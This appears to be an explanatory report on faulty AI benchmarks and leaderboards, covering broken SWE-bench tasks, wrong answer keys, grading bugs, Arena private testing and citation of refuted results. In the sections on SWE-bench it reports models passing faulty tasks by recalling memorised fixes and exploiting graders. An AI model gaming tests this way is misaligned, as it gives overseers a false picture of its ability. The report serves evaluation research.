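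OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July, after the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* applied an automated filter to the instructions, the tests and previous attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

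Much of the gap between the two reviews comes from tests that are too lenient. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all Pro tasks, and the agents chose it in only 4.1%. Excluding those tasks, the engineers found about 180 tasks with faults that hinder a correct solution, and the agents found about 170. Each count is about a quarter of the benchmark, close to the top of the earlier outside estimate.

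The number of lenient tests is less certain. OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which leave out bad solutions that a test wrongly accepted. The February critic, who picked tasks at random, found lenient tests far more often. OpenAI's count is probably too low, but the critic used a small sample and relied heavily on one model to interpret the code.

### What developers reported next

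Anthropic published the highest scores in this period. On 9 June, more than three months after the first audit, it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scores 95% on Verified and 80% on Pro, and that Mythos 5 scores about half a point more on each. The card describes Verified as 500 problems "each verified by human engineers as solvable". OpenAI ran that check in 2024, but had already announced by the time of the card that the check had missed at least 82 bad tasks. The same page refers readers to an earlier system card for Anthropic's screening for memorisation, which responds to one of the two objections to Verified but not to the other, that some of its tests are faulty.

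OpenAI published its audit of Pro a month later, apparently on 8 July. The article is undated, but the programming blogger Simon Willison placed it the day before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. The launch announcement on 9 July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), still included Pro in its table of coding results. The company's new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 64.6%, compared with 80% for Fable 5 and 80.3% for Mythos 5. The page has footnotes about computing costs and the settings of several other tests, but none about the roughly 220 broken tasks that OpenAI had just announced. The text above the table promotes the model's results on other coding benchmarks and doesn't mention Pro.

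Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, reports 96.0% on Verified and 79.2% on Pro. Verified no longer appears in the summary table at the front of the capabilities chapter, only in the text, which still describes its tasks as verified by engineers. The text mentions neither audit, and this time it doesn't mention memorisation screening either.

By 1 September Anthropic had dropped Verified. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports 81.2% on Pro without a caveat, and leaves out an earlier claim that Pro's answers were less likely to have leaked. On the same page, it warns that the hidden tests in DeepSWE, a different coding benchmark, often fit a single reference solution, and that Fable 5.1 failed some of them with code that was equally good or more rigorous. OpenAI had found the same fault in SWE-bench. Fable 5.1 scored 67.4% on DeepSWE,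 slightly below the two previous Anthropic models, but had the highest score in the table on Pro.

Anthropic has also repaired other people's benchmarks. For the September card, experts corrected the wording of 31 of the 71 problems in a physics test called CritPt, and Anthropic labelled the result "CritPT-Corrected". On ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program without seeing its code, Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks because even the original program did poorly on the hidden tests. The company therefore knows how to screen out faulty tasks and disclose the change, but it did neither for Pro.

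LLM Reference's tracker page, *SWE-bench Pro*, lists the later scores as 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.0% for Claude Fable 5.2, which was released on 9 November. It attributes both to Anthropic's system cards. Anthropic's main product page for the new model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, has no SWE-bench row and uses newer coding tests instead. A reader of that page would think Anthropic had stopped using SWE-bench Pro, even though the tracker ranks the new model first on it.

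Other developers still report Pro. LLM Reference ranks 66 models on it and labels the benchmark "active". Its reasons for caution include old data and small differences between models, but not broken tasks. Two developers on the list tried to deal with the faults. Alibaba's Qwen team corrected the tasks it considered problematic and ran its models again, and the makers of the Ornith model counted as wrong any solution that exploited the grader. LLM Reference lists their results together with scores from the uncorrected benchmark and explains the differences in notes under each entry, but the numbers are no longer comparable.

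Most of these cases count as persistence under the definition used here, though of an unusual kind. The 95% and 96% scores were new measurements, so no critic had challenged them. But laboratories kept using Verified as evidence of ability after the organisation that created it had explained why it no longer was. The June card is a partial exception because it mentions memorisation.

### The arithmetic of a very high score

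If the audits are right, these scores have an odd implication. Let b be the share of faulty tasks in a benchmark, p the model's pass rate on sound tasks and q its pass rate on faulty ones. The overall score s is then

s = (1 − b)p + bq

A developer publishes s, and the audit gives b. To find the lowest value of q that fits, assume that the model solved every sound task, so that p = 1. Rearranging gives

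q ≥ 1 − (1 − s) / b

Fable 5 scored 95% on Verified, so it failed 25 of the 500 tasks. At least 82 of the tasks (16.4%) are faulty. Even if all 25 failures were among those 82, the model still passed the other 57, or 70% of them. If it failed any sound tasks, it passed more of the faulty ones. For example, if it solved 98% of the sound tasks, it must have passed 80% of the faulty ones. Finding more faulty tasks would also raise the 70% minimum, because the number of failures stays the same.

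A model that solved every sound task and no faulty ones would score 83.6% on Verified. The best score at the time of the February audit was 80.9%, still below that level.

For Pro, b should include only the 170 to 180 tasks whose tests reject correct solutions, because a lenient test does not stop a good solution from passing. That puts b between 23.3% and 24.6%, and the ceiling between 75% and 77%. Fable 5.2 scored 93.0%, so it failed about 51 of the 731 tasks and must have passed at least 70% to 72% of the tasks that have those faulty tests. Using OpenAI's full counts of broken tasks would raise that minimum to 74% to 79%, which is too high because lenient tasks are easy to pass. The calculation assumes that Anthropic used the public set of 731 tasks, but its system cards from June to September do not name the set.

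| Model | Benchmark | Score | Minimum share of blocking tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Verified | 88.6% | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Verified | 95% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Verified | 96.0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Pro | 64.6% | none |
| Claude Fable 5 | Pro | 80% | 14–19% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Pro | 81.2% | 19–24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Pro | 89.9% | 57–59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Pro | 93.0% | 70–72% |

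The scores in the table are also a poor measure of the difference between two models. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 7.4 points on Verified, or 37 tasks. Both scores are above the ceiling, so the two models may have solved exactly the same sound tasks, with the whole improvement coming from faulty ones.

The comparison in OpenAI's launch table, where Fable 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by about 15 points on Pro, has the same problem. Suppose both models solved 84% of the tasks that don't block a correct solution. If Sol passed none of the blocking tasks and Fable 5 passed about two thirds, they would get the reported scores of 64.6% and 80%. Such an extreme split is unlikely, and Fable 5 may well be the better programmer, but the two Pro scores alone are not enough to establish that.

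### How a model could pass a broken task

Memorization is the explanation with the most direct evidence, at least for Verified. OpenAI found three companies' models reproducing solutions from memory, and GPT-5.2 used a remembered detail to pass a test that it could hardly have passed otherwise. Endor Labs, a software security company, found the same behavior in Fable 5 on a benchmark that tests whether models write secure code. It confirmed cheating in 38 of 200 tasks, almost always because the model remembered the published fix from its training data. Recall would have to be much more common than that to explain a 70% pass rate on Verified's faulty tasks, although Verified has been public for longer and developers discuss it far more.

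The case that models have memorized tasks is weaker for Pro, but it has probably grown. In February, OpenAI's probe found little contamination in models from that time. Pro has been public since 2025, and Anthropic gives May 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Opus 5 and June 2026 for Fable 5.1. These models had more opportunity to see the tasks and any online discussion of the answers, though that doesn't prove they did.

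A strong model might also guess what the hidden tests require. Programmers follow conventions, so a model may infer the name "get_annotation" from the names of similar functions nearby. OpenAI acknowledged that some models might arrive at that name by intuition. Its July reviewers tried to allow for this by letting their agents read the rest of each project, since nearby code often clarifies instructions that seem ambiguous. Guessing works less well when the tests cover bugs that the issue never mentions, though a thorough model might find and fix those too. If guessing explains the high scores, they reflect a real and useful skill, since human programmers also have to infer what their colleagues expect.

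A model that gets the name right may have guessed it or remembered it. Repeated attempts would help to show which, because a model that remembers the name should be right nearly every time, while one that guesses should be right only some of the time. Anthropic runs each SWE-bench task five times, but in its system cards it reports only the average over all tasks.

Lenient tests inflate scores by counting incomplete work as a success. But leniency outside the blocking group cannot lower the minimum values in the table, which already assume that the model passes every task outside that group. Leniency would help explain the scores only if the same task had tests that were too strict in one respect and too loose in another. OpenAI's engineers did often give tasks more than one label. Models can also exploit weaknesses in a grader, which is presumably why Ornith's makers checked for it.

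The auditors may have exaggerated the faults. A task they call "extremely difficult" may still be possible, and six engineers who agree that a test is unfair can still be wrong about whether a model could pass it. But the error on Verified would have to be large. For Fable 5's 95% score to need no special explanation, ordinary good work would have to be enough to pass at least 57 of the 82 tasks they judged faulty. Even if only half of the 82 were faulty, Fable 5 must still have passed at least about 39% of that half.

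OpenAI also had a motive to criticize Pro. Willison suggested that Fable 5's large lead on the benchmark may help explain the timing of OpenAI's criticism. The timing is suspicious, but OpenAI's motives don't affect whether the criticism is correct. An outsider had made the same complaint in February, when OpenAI was recommending Pro, and anyone can check it against the public tasks.

These explanations are compatible, and the published numbers don't show how much each contributes. Memorization probably accounts for a good part of the highest Verified scores, because researchers have found evidence of it in several models and no comparable evidence that guessing succeeds so often. The cause of the Pro scores is less certain. A developer could answer much of this question by reporting its pass rate on the flagged tasks separately from the rest, but none of the system cards from June to September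 does this.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Wrong answer keys cause a similar problem in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, intended it to be hard even for specialists. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, estimated that published research directly contradicts about 29% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The makers responded with their own expert review, which put the rate of disagreement in biology, chemistry and health at about 18%. They have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions.

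A model that answered every chemistry and biology question correctly would score 71% in those subjects if 29% of the official answers are wrong, and 82% if 18% are wrong. A model could score higher only by giving some of the wrong official answers, either because it made the same mistakes as the question writers or because it had seen the answer key. The error estimates don't cover mathematics, history or the other subjects, so they can't be used to calculate a maximum score for the whole exam.

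Developers still report scores on the original version. Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2 lists a score of 74.2% with search and other tools, ahead of 67.7% for Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The page has no separate figure for chemistry or biology and no note about disputed answers.

Anthropic takes precautions against contamination. For the tests in the September system card, it blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had another model read every transcript. If a model had found an answer on one of those sites, Anthropic marked the question as wrong. These precautions matter for a model that can search the web, but they don't correct questions whose official answer is wrong. A model that looks up the research on such a question and follows it loses the point.

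## What auditors found when they recomputed leaderboards

In SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, the faults were in the tasks and answer keys. A score can also be wrong when the tasks are sound, because the evaluation software may skip the grading, miscount the cost or store the wrong record. Outsiders can find such errors if a leaderboard publishes its raw files, though few people check them. Those who checked found errors large enough to change which agent ranked higher, but they also made some errors themselves.

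### Half the episodes went ungraded

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) compares AI agents on accuracy and cost. It is run by a Princeton University group that includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had spotted the flaw in the prime-number test. The group built HAL to raise standards, with one shared harness for all agents and full records that anyone can download. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) recomputed parts of the leaderboard from those records without running any models.

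In TAU-bench Airline, one of HAL's tests, an agent handles 50 requests from an airline customer, such as changing a flight. A second language model plays the customer. HAL ran nine models on the test in two scaffolds, the programs that turn a model into an agent by passing messages and tool results back and forth. Tool-Calling is a scaffold made for this benchmark, and Generalist is HAL's all-purpose one. On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling and did worse with eight of the nine models. It looked as if making an agent general-purpose greatly reduced its performance.

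TAU-bench never graded about half of Generalist's episodes. It grades an episode only when it formally ends, either because the agent uses a tool that closes the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or because the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. Generalist finishes its work, sends the customer one closing message and exits. Episodes in which it had transferred the customer to a human were graded. In the others, the customer usually didn't send the stop marker, so the grader never compared the database with the correct result. HAL stored these ungraded episodes with a reward of zero, the same as a failure.

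By Liu's count, the grader ran on 98% of episodes in the Tool-Calling scaffold and 51% in the Generalist scaffold. Liu graded the rest by replaying the agent's actions and applying the benchmark's own rule. Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, though both figures include Claude Opus 4, which had no Tool-Calling run. Across the nine models that ran in both scaffolds, the 13-point accuracy gap between the scaffolds disappeared.

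| Model | Tool-Calling, re-graded | Generalist, published | Generalist, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

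Each Generalist figure is based on only 40 to 82 episodes, so differences of a few points between the scaffolds mean little. The shift towards Generalist is much better supported because it appears for every model.

The corrected scores still don't measure ability cleanly. Most of the gain came from tasks in which the agent only has to look something up. The benchmark passes these whenever the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that did nothing could also pass. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist rose only from 0.28 to 0.33, but the evidence is better. In all 23 ungraded episodes that passed, Liu found the required change among the agent's own actions, so HAL had stored solved tasks as failures.

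HAL's page for *τ-bench (airline, original)*, another spelling of the same benchmark, warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems in their grading or instructions. Liu took the grading rule as given, so although the audit makes the comparison between the two scaffolds fair, both scores may still misstate how well agents serve customers.

### Doubled costs and borrowed actions

HAL also reports what each run cost. When its harness calls a model, a wrapper library passes the call to the provider's software, and both may log the same tokens. HAL added up all the log entries, so it counted tokens twice whenever both had logged them. Of the 134 runs with logs, HAL listed exactly double the real cost for 70 and the correct cost for 46. Its *TAU-bench Airline* table lists $149.98 for one run of Claude Opus 4.1 when the log supports $74.99, and either is a believable price for 50 tasks.

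The third error added the grader's actions to the records of what agents did. To determine the correct final state of the database, the grader resets it and carries out the reference solution with the same function that the agent uses. That function adds every action to a list, which HAL then saved as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of these, the agent had used no tools, yet the record contains the complete reference solution.

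Step counts taken from these files include the grader's steps as well as the agent's. Training a model on the files would contaminate it with the answers. Cutting off the end of each record doesn't fully solve the problem, because in some records the harness added the agent's closing message after the grader had finished.

### Re-grading with a faulty grader

Re-grading is reliable only if the new grader handles the old files correctly. Liu tested this on τ²-bench, a successor to TAU-bench from the company Sierra, by re-grading public files with four versions of the benchmark's software.

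Version 1.0.1 fixed the grading of banking tasks. Sierra warned users that the old and new scores were not comparable and published tables of both. Liu found no passes that turned into fails, so the fix only raised scores. It raised some more than others, and Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth among 17 entries.

The earlier version 1.0.0 had changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Sierra listed the changes but did not warn that they affected comparisons. When Liu applied the new criteria to four older files, 77 of 800 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. The changes in score ranged from −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places.

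The telecom tasks produced the largest error. Some of their files come from "solo" runs, in which the agent also operates the customer's tools. The software recognizes these runs by checking for one agent name. Four files list a slightly different agent name, so the software rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools, and every attempt to use one returned "not found". The software printed a warning each time, carried on and reported a score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one from 0.99 to 0.17. A similar file with the expected agent name kept its original score, which suggests that the name check caused the drops.

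Liu does not report that any of these collapsed scores reached a leaderboard. But a critic who re-graded those files could have sincerely but wrongly reported that four sound scores were greatly inflated.

### Notes beside unchanged numbers

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026, and one of HAL's maintainers confirmed them on 7 October. The team had found the same errors in its own files and had put notes on the leaderboard. By 3 November, HAL had explained the double counting in its cost note, warned that it was not uniform and stated that the costs had not yet been recalculated. On the airline page, HAL described Generalist's scores as a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's. In another note, it told users to remove the reference actions before treating the rest as the agent's. The archived numbers and records had not changed.

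HAL had gone further in December 2025, when it took down the results from a third scaffold, Few Shot, after finding test questions among its worked examples. HAL may have done less in the later case because recalculating costs for dozens of runs is harder than removing contaminated results, and because it had since stopped adding new models and archived its code.

Liu also told the maintainers of TAU-bench about the code that mixes the grader's actions with the agent's, and told Sierra's τ²-bench maintainers about the telecom fault. No maintainer had replied to either report by 3 November. A volunteer had written a fix for the name check, but nobody had merged it.

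HAL's pages no longer meet the definition of persistence, since they show the challenge beside the score. But the notes don't appear in records downloaded before October or beside scores copied into papers. Liu therefore suggests adding a machine-readable list of errors to the dataset, so that anyone who downloads the files also gets the warning.

Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such errors are. Liu expects more elsewhere because other agent tests also have grading that depends on how a conversation ends, several layers of logging, and graders that change while old scores stay up. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has tested it on a representative sample of leaderboards.

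### A grader that marked its own answer

Running the reference solution inside the agent's environment can also corrupt scores. TAU-bench's grader leaves the database in the solved state instead of restoring what the agent left. TAU-bench's own software avoids this error because it records the agent's result before the reset. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) used a separate harness that called the grader again after the session, when the grader was comparing the reference solution with itself. An agent that said goodbye without changing anything could therefore pass the database check.

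This setup affected 4,320 of Chen's episodes, in which four agents worked on 30 shop tasks with various simulated customers. To correct the results, Chen replayed each agent's logged actions on a clean database. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. All 1,244 verdicts that changed went from pass to fail, as expected from this fault. The replay also exactly reproduced all 33,402 original tool responses and the verdicts for 137 episodes that had escaped the problem because they hit a step limit.

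| Agent | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | −33.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | −24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | −33.1 |

The fault was in how Chen's harness used the grader, so the drop does not mean that public TAU-bench scores are 29 points too high. The 65.5% figure may still be wrong, because Chen kept a separate flaw in the benchmark itself, which accepts a required number even if it appears inside a longer, incorrect one.

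The uneven changes matter more than the average. Let tᵢ be the score that a working grader would give model i, and eᵢ the error. The published score sᵢ is tᵢ + eᵢ, and the difference between two models is

sᵢ − sⱼ = (tᵢ − tⱼ) + (eᵢ − eⱼ)

If every model has the same error, the last term is zero, so the ranking and the gaps are right even though all the scores are wrong. Here the errors were 33.6 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 24.5 for Qwen3.7-Plus. The fault gave DeepSeek about 9 extra points relative to Qwen, which turned a deficit of 8.8 into a lead of 0.3.

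That lead was too small to be statistically meaningful, so the original table had not identified a winner. After the correction, two Qwen models were clearly ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on these tasks, a difference the original table had hidden. The 1.2-point gap between the two Qwen models could still be due to chance.

A uniform error can still mislead anyone who compares a score with a fixed standard, such as human performance, but it is easier to fix because one adjustment corrects the whole column. HAL cannot correct its cost column by halving every figure, because many are already right. Its accuracy–cost chart, which shows which agents offer the best results for the money, therefore has errors that readers cannot correct themselves.

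### Llama 4's other version

The errors so far were accidents. Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, shows how developers can influence a ranking through their choice of what to submit. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, and ignoring ties, the chance that model i beats model j is

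P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

where R is a model's rating. A 100-point lead therefore means winning about 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead little more than half.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417" (launch text quoted in Willison's *llama 4*). That score put it just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported that testers then noticed the model on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had made available. Meta had disclosed the difference by labelling the tested version as experimental and optimized for conversation.

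Arena's operators released more than 2,000 of the match-ups so that people could compare the answers. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, they wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized, and they promised to change their rules. They also had people vote on the released version, which ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *metas llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. However, models many places apart can have similar ratings.

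It was a mistake to treat the experimental model's rating of 1417 as evidence about the model that people could download. Nothing suggests that the rating was wrong for the experimental model.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested at least 27 private versions on the site before the Llama 4 launch. The researchers had collected thousands of match-ups between January and March to identify the unnamed models. Google had 10 private versions in that period, and academic laboratories had none. Developers could see how their private versions scored, release one and leave the other scores unpublished.

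Choosing the highest score raises a rating even if all the versions are equally good, because each rating depends partly on which visitors happened to vote. If the ratings follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest will on average be about μ + 1.5σ for 10 versions, μ + 1.9σ for 20 and μ + 2σ for 27.

To check this on the real site, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

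Ordinary leaderboards have a milder form of this problem. Private testing gives one developer several chances at a lucky score, but even without it or anything improper, the top score is the highest of many and so is likely to include some luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimated that the leader's score was more than one point too high on seven of 14 benchmarks. On 12 of the 14, the data could not separate the leader from at least one rival. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 models belonged in the leading group.

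#### The operators' reply

The site's operators first responded that they publish a score only for the model that a developer releases. Willison objected that this ignored the main complaint, that a developer could test dozens of versions and hide all but the best. LMArena's longer reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, addressed that complaint by arguing that new visitors keep voting after a release, so any early luck soon disappears. The operators estimated that a developer who ran 50 private tests would have an advantage of about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and less as more votes came in.

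This estimate is plausible for the part of the gain that comes from luck. The ratings of the two identical copies had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is a 95% interval, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the luckiest of 27 identical models would start with a rating roughly 20 points too high. More votes would shrink that error. Even 11 points can move a model up a place or two when four models are within 17 points of each other.

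The paper's larger estimates are less reliable. Its summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while its main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. All else equal, testing more versions cannot produce a smaller gain. By the formula above, the first figure implies a σ of about 65 and the second about 27. LMArena was right to object that such figures depend on how much variation the researchers assumed.

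Neither side can determine how much of the gain reflects real differences between versions. LMArena considers it a benefit if developers find and release their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers will instead find the version that best suits the site's voters. The Llama 4 case supports their worry, since the version that did well was not the one Meta offered for download.

Some of the other disagreements were about labels. LMArena complained that the paper gave open models 8.8% of the activity, when the correct share was 40.9%. The revised paper gives 8.9% to fully open-source models and 29.7% to models with only public weights, or 38.6% together. LMArena also disputed a reported 112% improvement from training on Arena data. The researchers had measured it on ArenaHard, a separate set of 500 prompts scored by an AI judge, where the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The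 paper's abstract names ArenaHard, but the number is misleading when repeated without that detail.

Both sides had something to gain. LMArena was defending its product, and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which the paper discloses is a participant with its own models on the site.

#### What changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The site adopted one in full and left the most important one aside.

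| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish all scores, including those of private versions | Developers still receive private results and may withdraw a version |
| Set a public limit on private versions | No fixed number; "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Show models most often where ratings are least certain | Mostly even, with more votes for new and leading models |
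| List all retired models | Public list since June 2025 |

Other changes deal more directly with the Llama 4 problem. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer who offers early access to a model through the site must confirm in writing that it is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the release version. Arena also marks any score that relies on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This rule is stricter than the one the operators planned in 2025, which would have applied such a label only if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once.

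It is unclear how much data outsiders can get. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025, which would let anyone recompute it. Its April 2026 rules promise only "a fraction of the data". Arena does now keep a public log of changes to its methods, the *Leaderboard Changelog*. In one entry, it explains why a measure of how well models use the command line had penalized models that made no errors, and warns that many scores have changed as a result. When Sierra changed τ²-bench's airline criteria, it did not warn that scores might no longer be comparable.

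### How audits go wrong

Audits are software, so like benchmarks they can fail without anyone noticing. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded the mistakes they made while checking five safety benchmarks with two small open models. They changed the questions slightly to see whether the scores moved, which is similar to the test in which altered coding tasks lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score.

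They describe five kinds of failure:

- **The change never reaches the model.** The researchers relabelled the answer options on two benchmarks, but the program that built the final prompts ignored the new labels. The model saw the same questions again, so its score looked perfectly stable.
- **The grader cannot read the answers.** On one test the program understood only 44% of a model's replies and marked the rest wrong.
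- **The grader measures the wrong thing.** A score of 99% on a test of stereotypes looked like excellent fairness. It meant that the model almost always preferred the stereotyped sentence.
- **The margin of error is wrong.** One calculation treated the original and altered versions of a question as unrelated, which distorted the uncertainty.
- **The result has two opposite meanings.** On a bias test, a model's answers did not change when the people in the questions belonged to a different group. That could mean that the model was fair or that the test did not work.

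The researchers introduced one of the grading errors while fixing an earlier fault. The new grader searched for the words "toxic" and "non-toxic" among the 50 most likely next tokens. Usually neither word was there, so the grader defaulted to the same answer. As a result, changes to format and wording appeared to have no effect, and changes meant to reverse the correct answer appeared to have an effect of 0.2, which was spurious. They noticed the error only when they looked at the underlying probabilities.

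Li and colleagues placed none of their 10 model–benchmark pairs in the most trustworthy category. No pair could have qualified, because two of the six required checks were still proposals, so the result is not evidence about the benchmarks. Their study shows that these failures happen in practice, but not how often.

Liu's first audit also had an error. It counted an episode as graded only if the grader's actions were at the end of the record, so it missed 73 Generalist episodes with those actions in the middle. Liu posted a correction on 2 November. Chen's October paper gives the earlier figure for affected records, 65.3% rather than 68%. Chen correctly describes it as the share that *end* with the reference solution, but a reader could easily mistake it for the total.

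### What a challenge has to show

A critic who says a score is wrong should first be able to reproduce it. Liu added up HAL's log entries the way HAL had and got the published token count in 133 of 134 runs. When Liu ran the grader on the 1,951 episodes HAL had graded, every result matched HAL's. The telecom re-grade would fail this test, because tools that had worked in the original runs returned "not found".

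The critic then needs to change only the faulty part and report the effect on each model, because an average can hide a change in ranking. Reading some of the affected episodes helps check the arithmetic. Generalist, for example, had made the right change to the database in 23 episodes, so its higher score did not come entirely from tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing.

Critics should also publish their own mistakes. Li and colleagues propose a log that records, for each error, how someone found it, what the wrong number was, how much the repair changed it and whether the repair had caused the problem. Confirmation from the publisher adds confidence, as it did for HAL, but it cannot be required, because a maintainer could then protect a wrong score by not answering.

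By these standards, HAL's doubled costs and the zeros for Generalist's ungraded episodes have been shown to be wrong, while the Arena ratings of models whose developers tested many private versions are only disputed. Singh and colleagues established that private testing took place and why it favours the developers who do it, but calculating how many points a particular model gained would require the scores its developer left unpublished.

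## What citation records show after a result is refuted

Later authors may take no notice when a critic shows a result to be wrong. The most detailed evidence comes from medicine and psychology, where authors formally cite the papers they rely on and databases record the citations. Researchers can compare citation counts from before and after a refutation, or check whether authors mention it in later papers. A refutation sometimes lowers the count considerably, but many authors who still cite the paper treat its result as sound and don't mention the refutation.

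### Contradicted medical claims

In 1993 two observational studies linked vitamin E supplements to roughly 40% fewer heart attacks and similar events. People in such studies choose whether to take a supplement, so those who do may be healthier to begin with. In January 2000 a large randomized trial, HOPE, found no benefit. In *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007) read 165 articles that cited the 1993 studies and judged whether each favoured vitamin E.

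| Year of citing article | Favourable | Equivocal | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| 2001 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 2005 | 50% | 16% | 34% |

Citation counts suggest a stronger correction. By 2006 the two studies were cited at 20% of their peak annual rate, while articles from the same journal and year were cited at 55% of their 1997 rate. The two studies therefore received about 64% fewer citations than expected from ordinary ageing (20/55 ≈ 0.36). Many authors may have stopped citing the studies because of the trials, which a survey of the remaining citations cannot detect.

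Of 44 articles from 2001 and 2005 that cited the HOPE trial, 10 (23%) still favoured vitamin E, compared with 50 (74%) of the 68 that did not cite it. The latter share is nearly the same as in 1997. These counts assume that two labels in the paper's first table are reversed, which is probably the case because the text says most of the articles cited HOPE, but the regression results fit only if most did not. The 50 articles would count as persistence under the definition used here, unless they mentioned another contradicting trial. The difference doesn't prove that reading about HOPE changed anyone's mind, since authors who already doubted vitamin E had more reason to cite the trial.

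Tatsioni and colleagues also looked at two other claims. By 1996, randomized trials had contradicted the idea that beta-carotene prevents cancer. Ten years later, 10 of 16 articles citing the most influential paper for the idea were still favourable, and none of the 10 cited the main contradicting trial. Trial results contradicted a similar claim about estrogen and dementia in 2004. In 2006, 29 of 47 citing articles were favourable, but 15 of those 29 cited the contradicting trial, and defenders argued that it had enrolled women who were too old or used the wrong form of the hormone. Sixteen articles is a very small sample, but the contrast suggests that authors may first argue with a refutation and later leave it out.

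The sampling method probably overstates how much the claim persisted in medicine as a whole, because people who defend a claim are more likely to cite the paper that made it. To check this, the researchers drew a separate sample of 29 articles from 2005 that cited HOPE. Only six favoured vitamin E, though just 12 were clearly unfavourable.

Articles in specialist journals were also far more likely to favour vitamin E than those in general medical journals. With the bar exam claim, by contrast, it was the specialists who passed on the correction. The difference may be because the medical specialists, as Tatsioni and colleagues suggest, were citing the 1993 studies to support their own lines of research.

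### Failed replications

Observational studies and trials often differ in who takes part and what they receive, so defenders of a refuted result can attribute the contradiction to those differences. A replication repeats an experiment as closely as possible, which leaves less room for that argument. In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) tracked citations of four psychological findings that large teams had failed to reproduce. One was ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves a person with less of it. The classic 1998 experiment had 67 participants and reported a difference between groups of about two standard deviations. In the replication, 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people and found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations.

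For the four effects, favourable citations of the original studies generally fell a little after the replication and unfavourable ones rose a little. Most articles that cited an original study left out the replication. Among those that cited the replication and still favoured the original, about half explained why. Such an explanation can be reasonable. For example, the ego depletion replication used a computer task that differed from the 1998 procedure.

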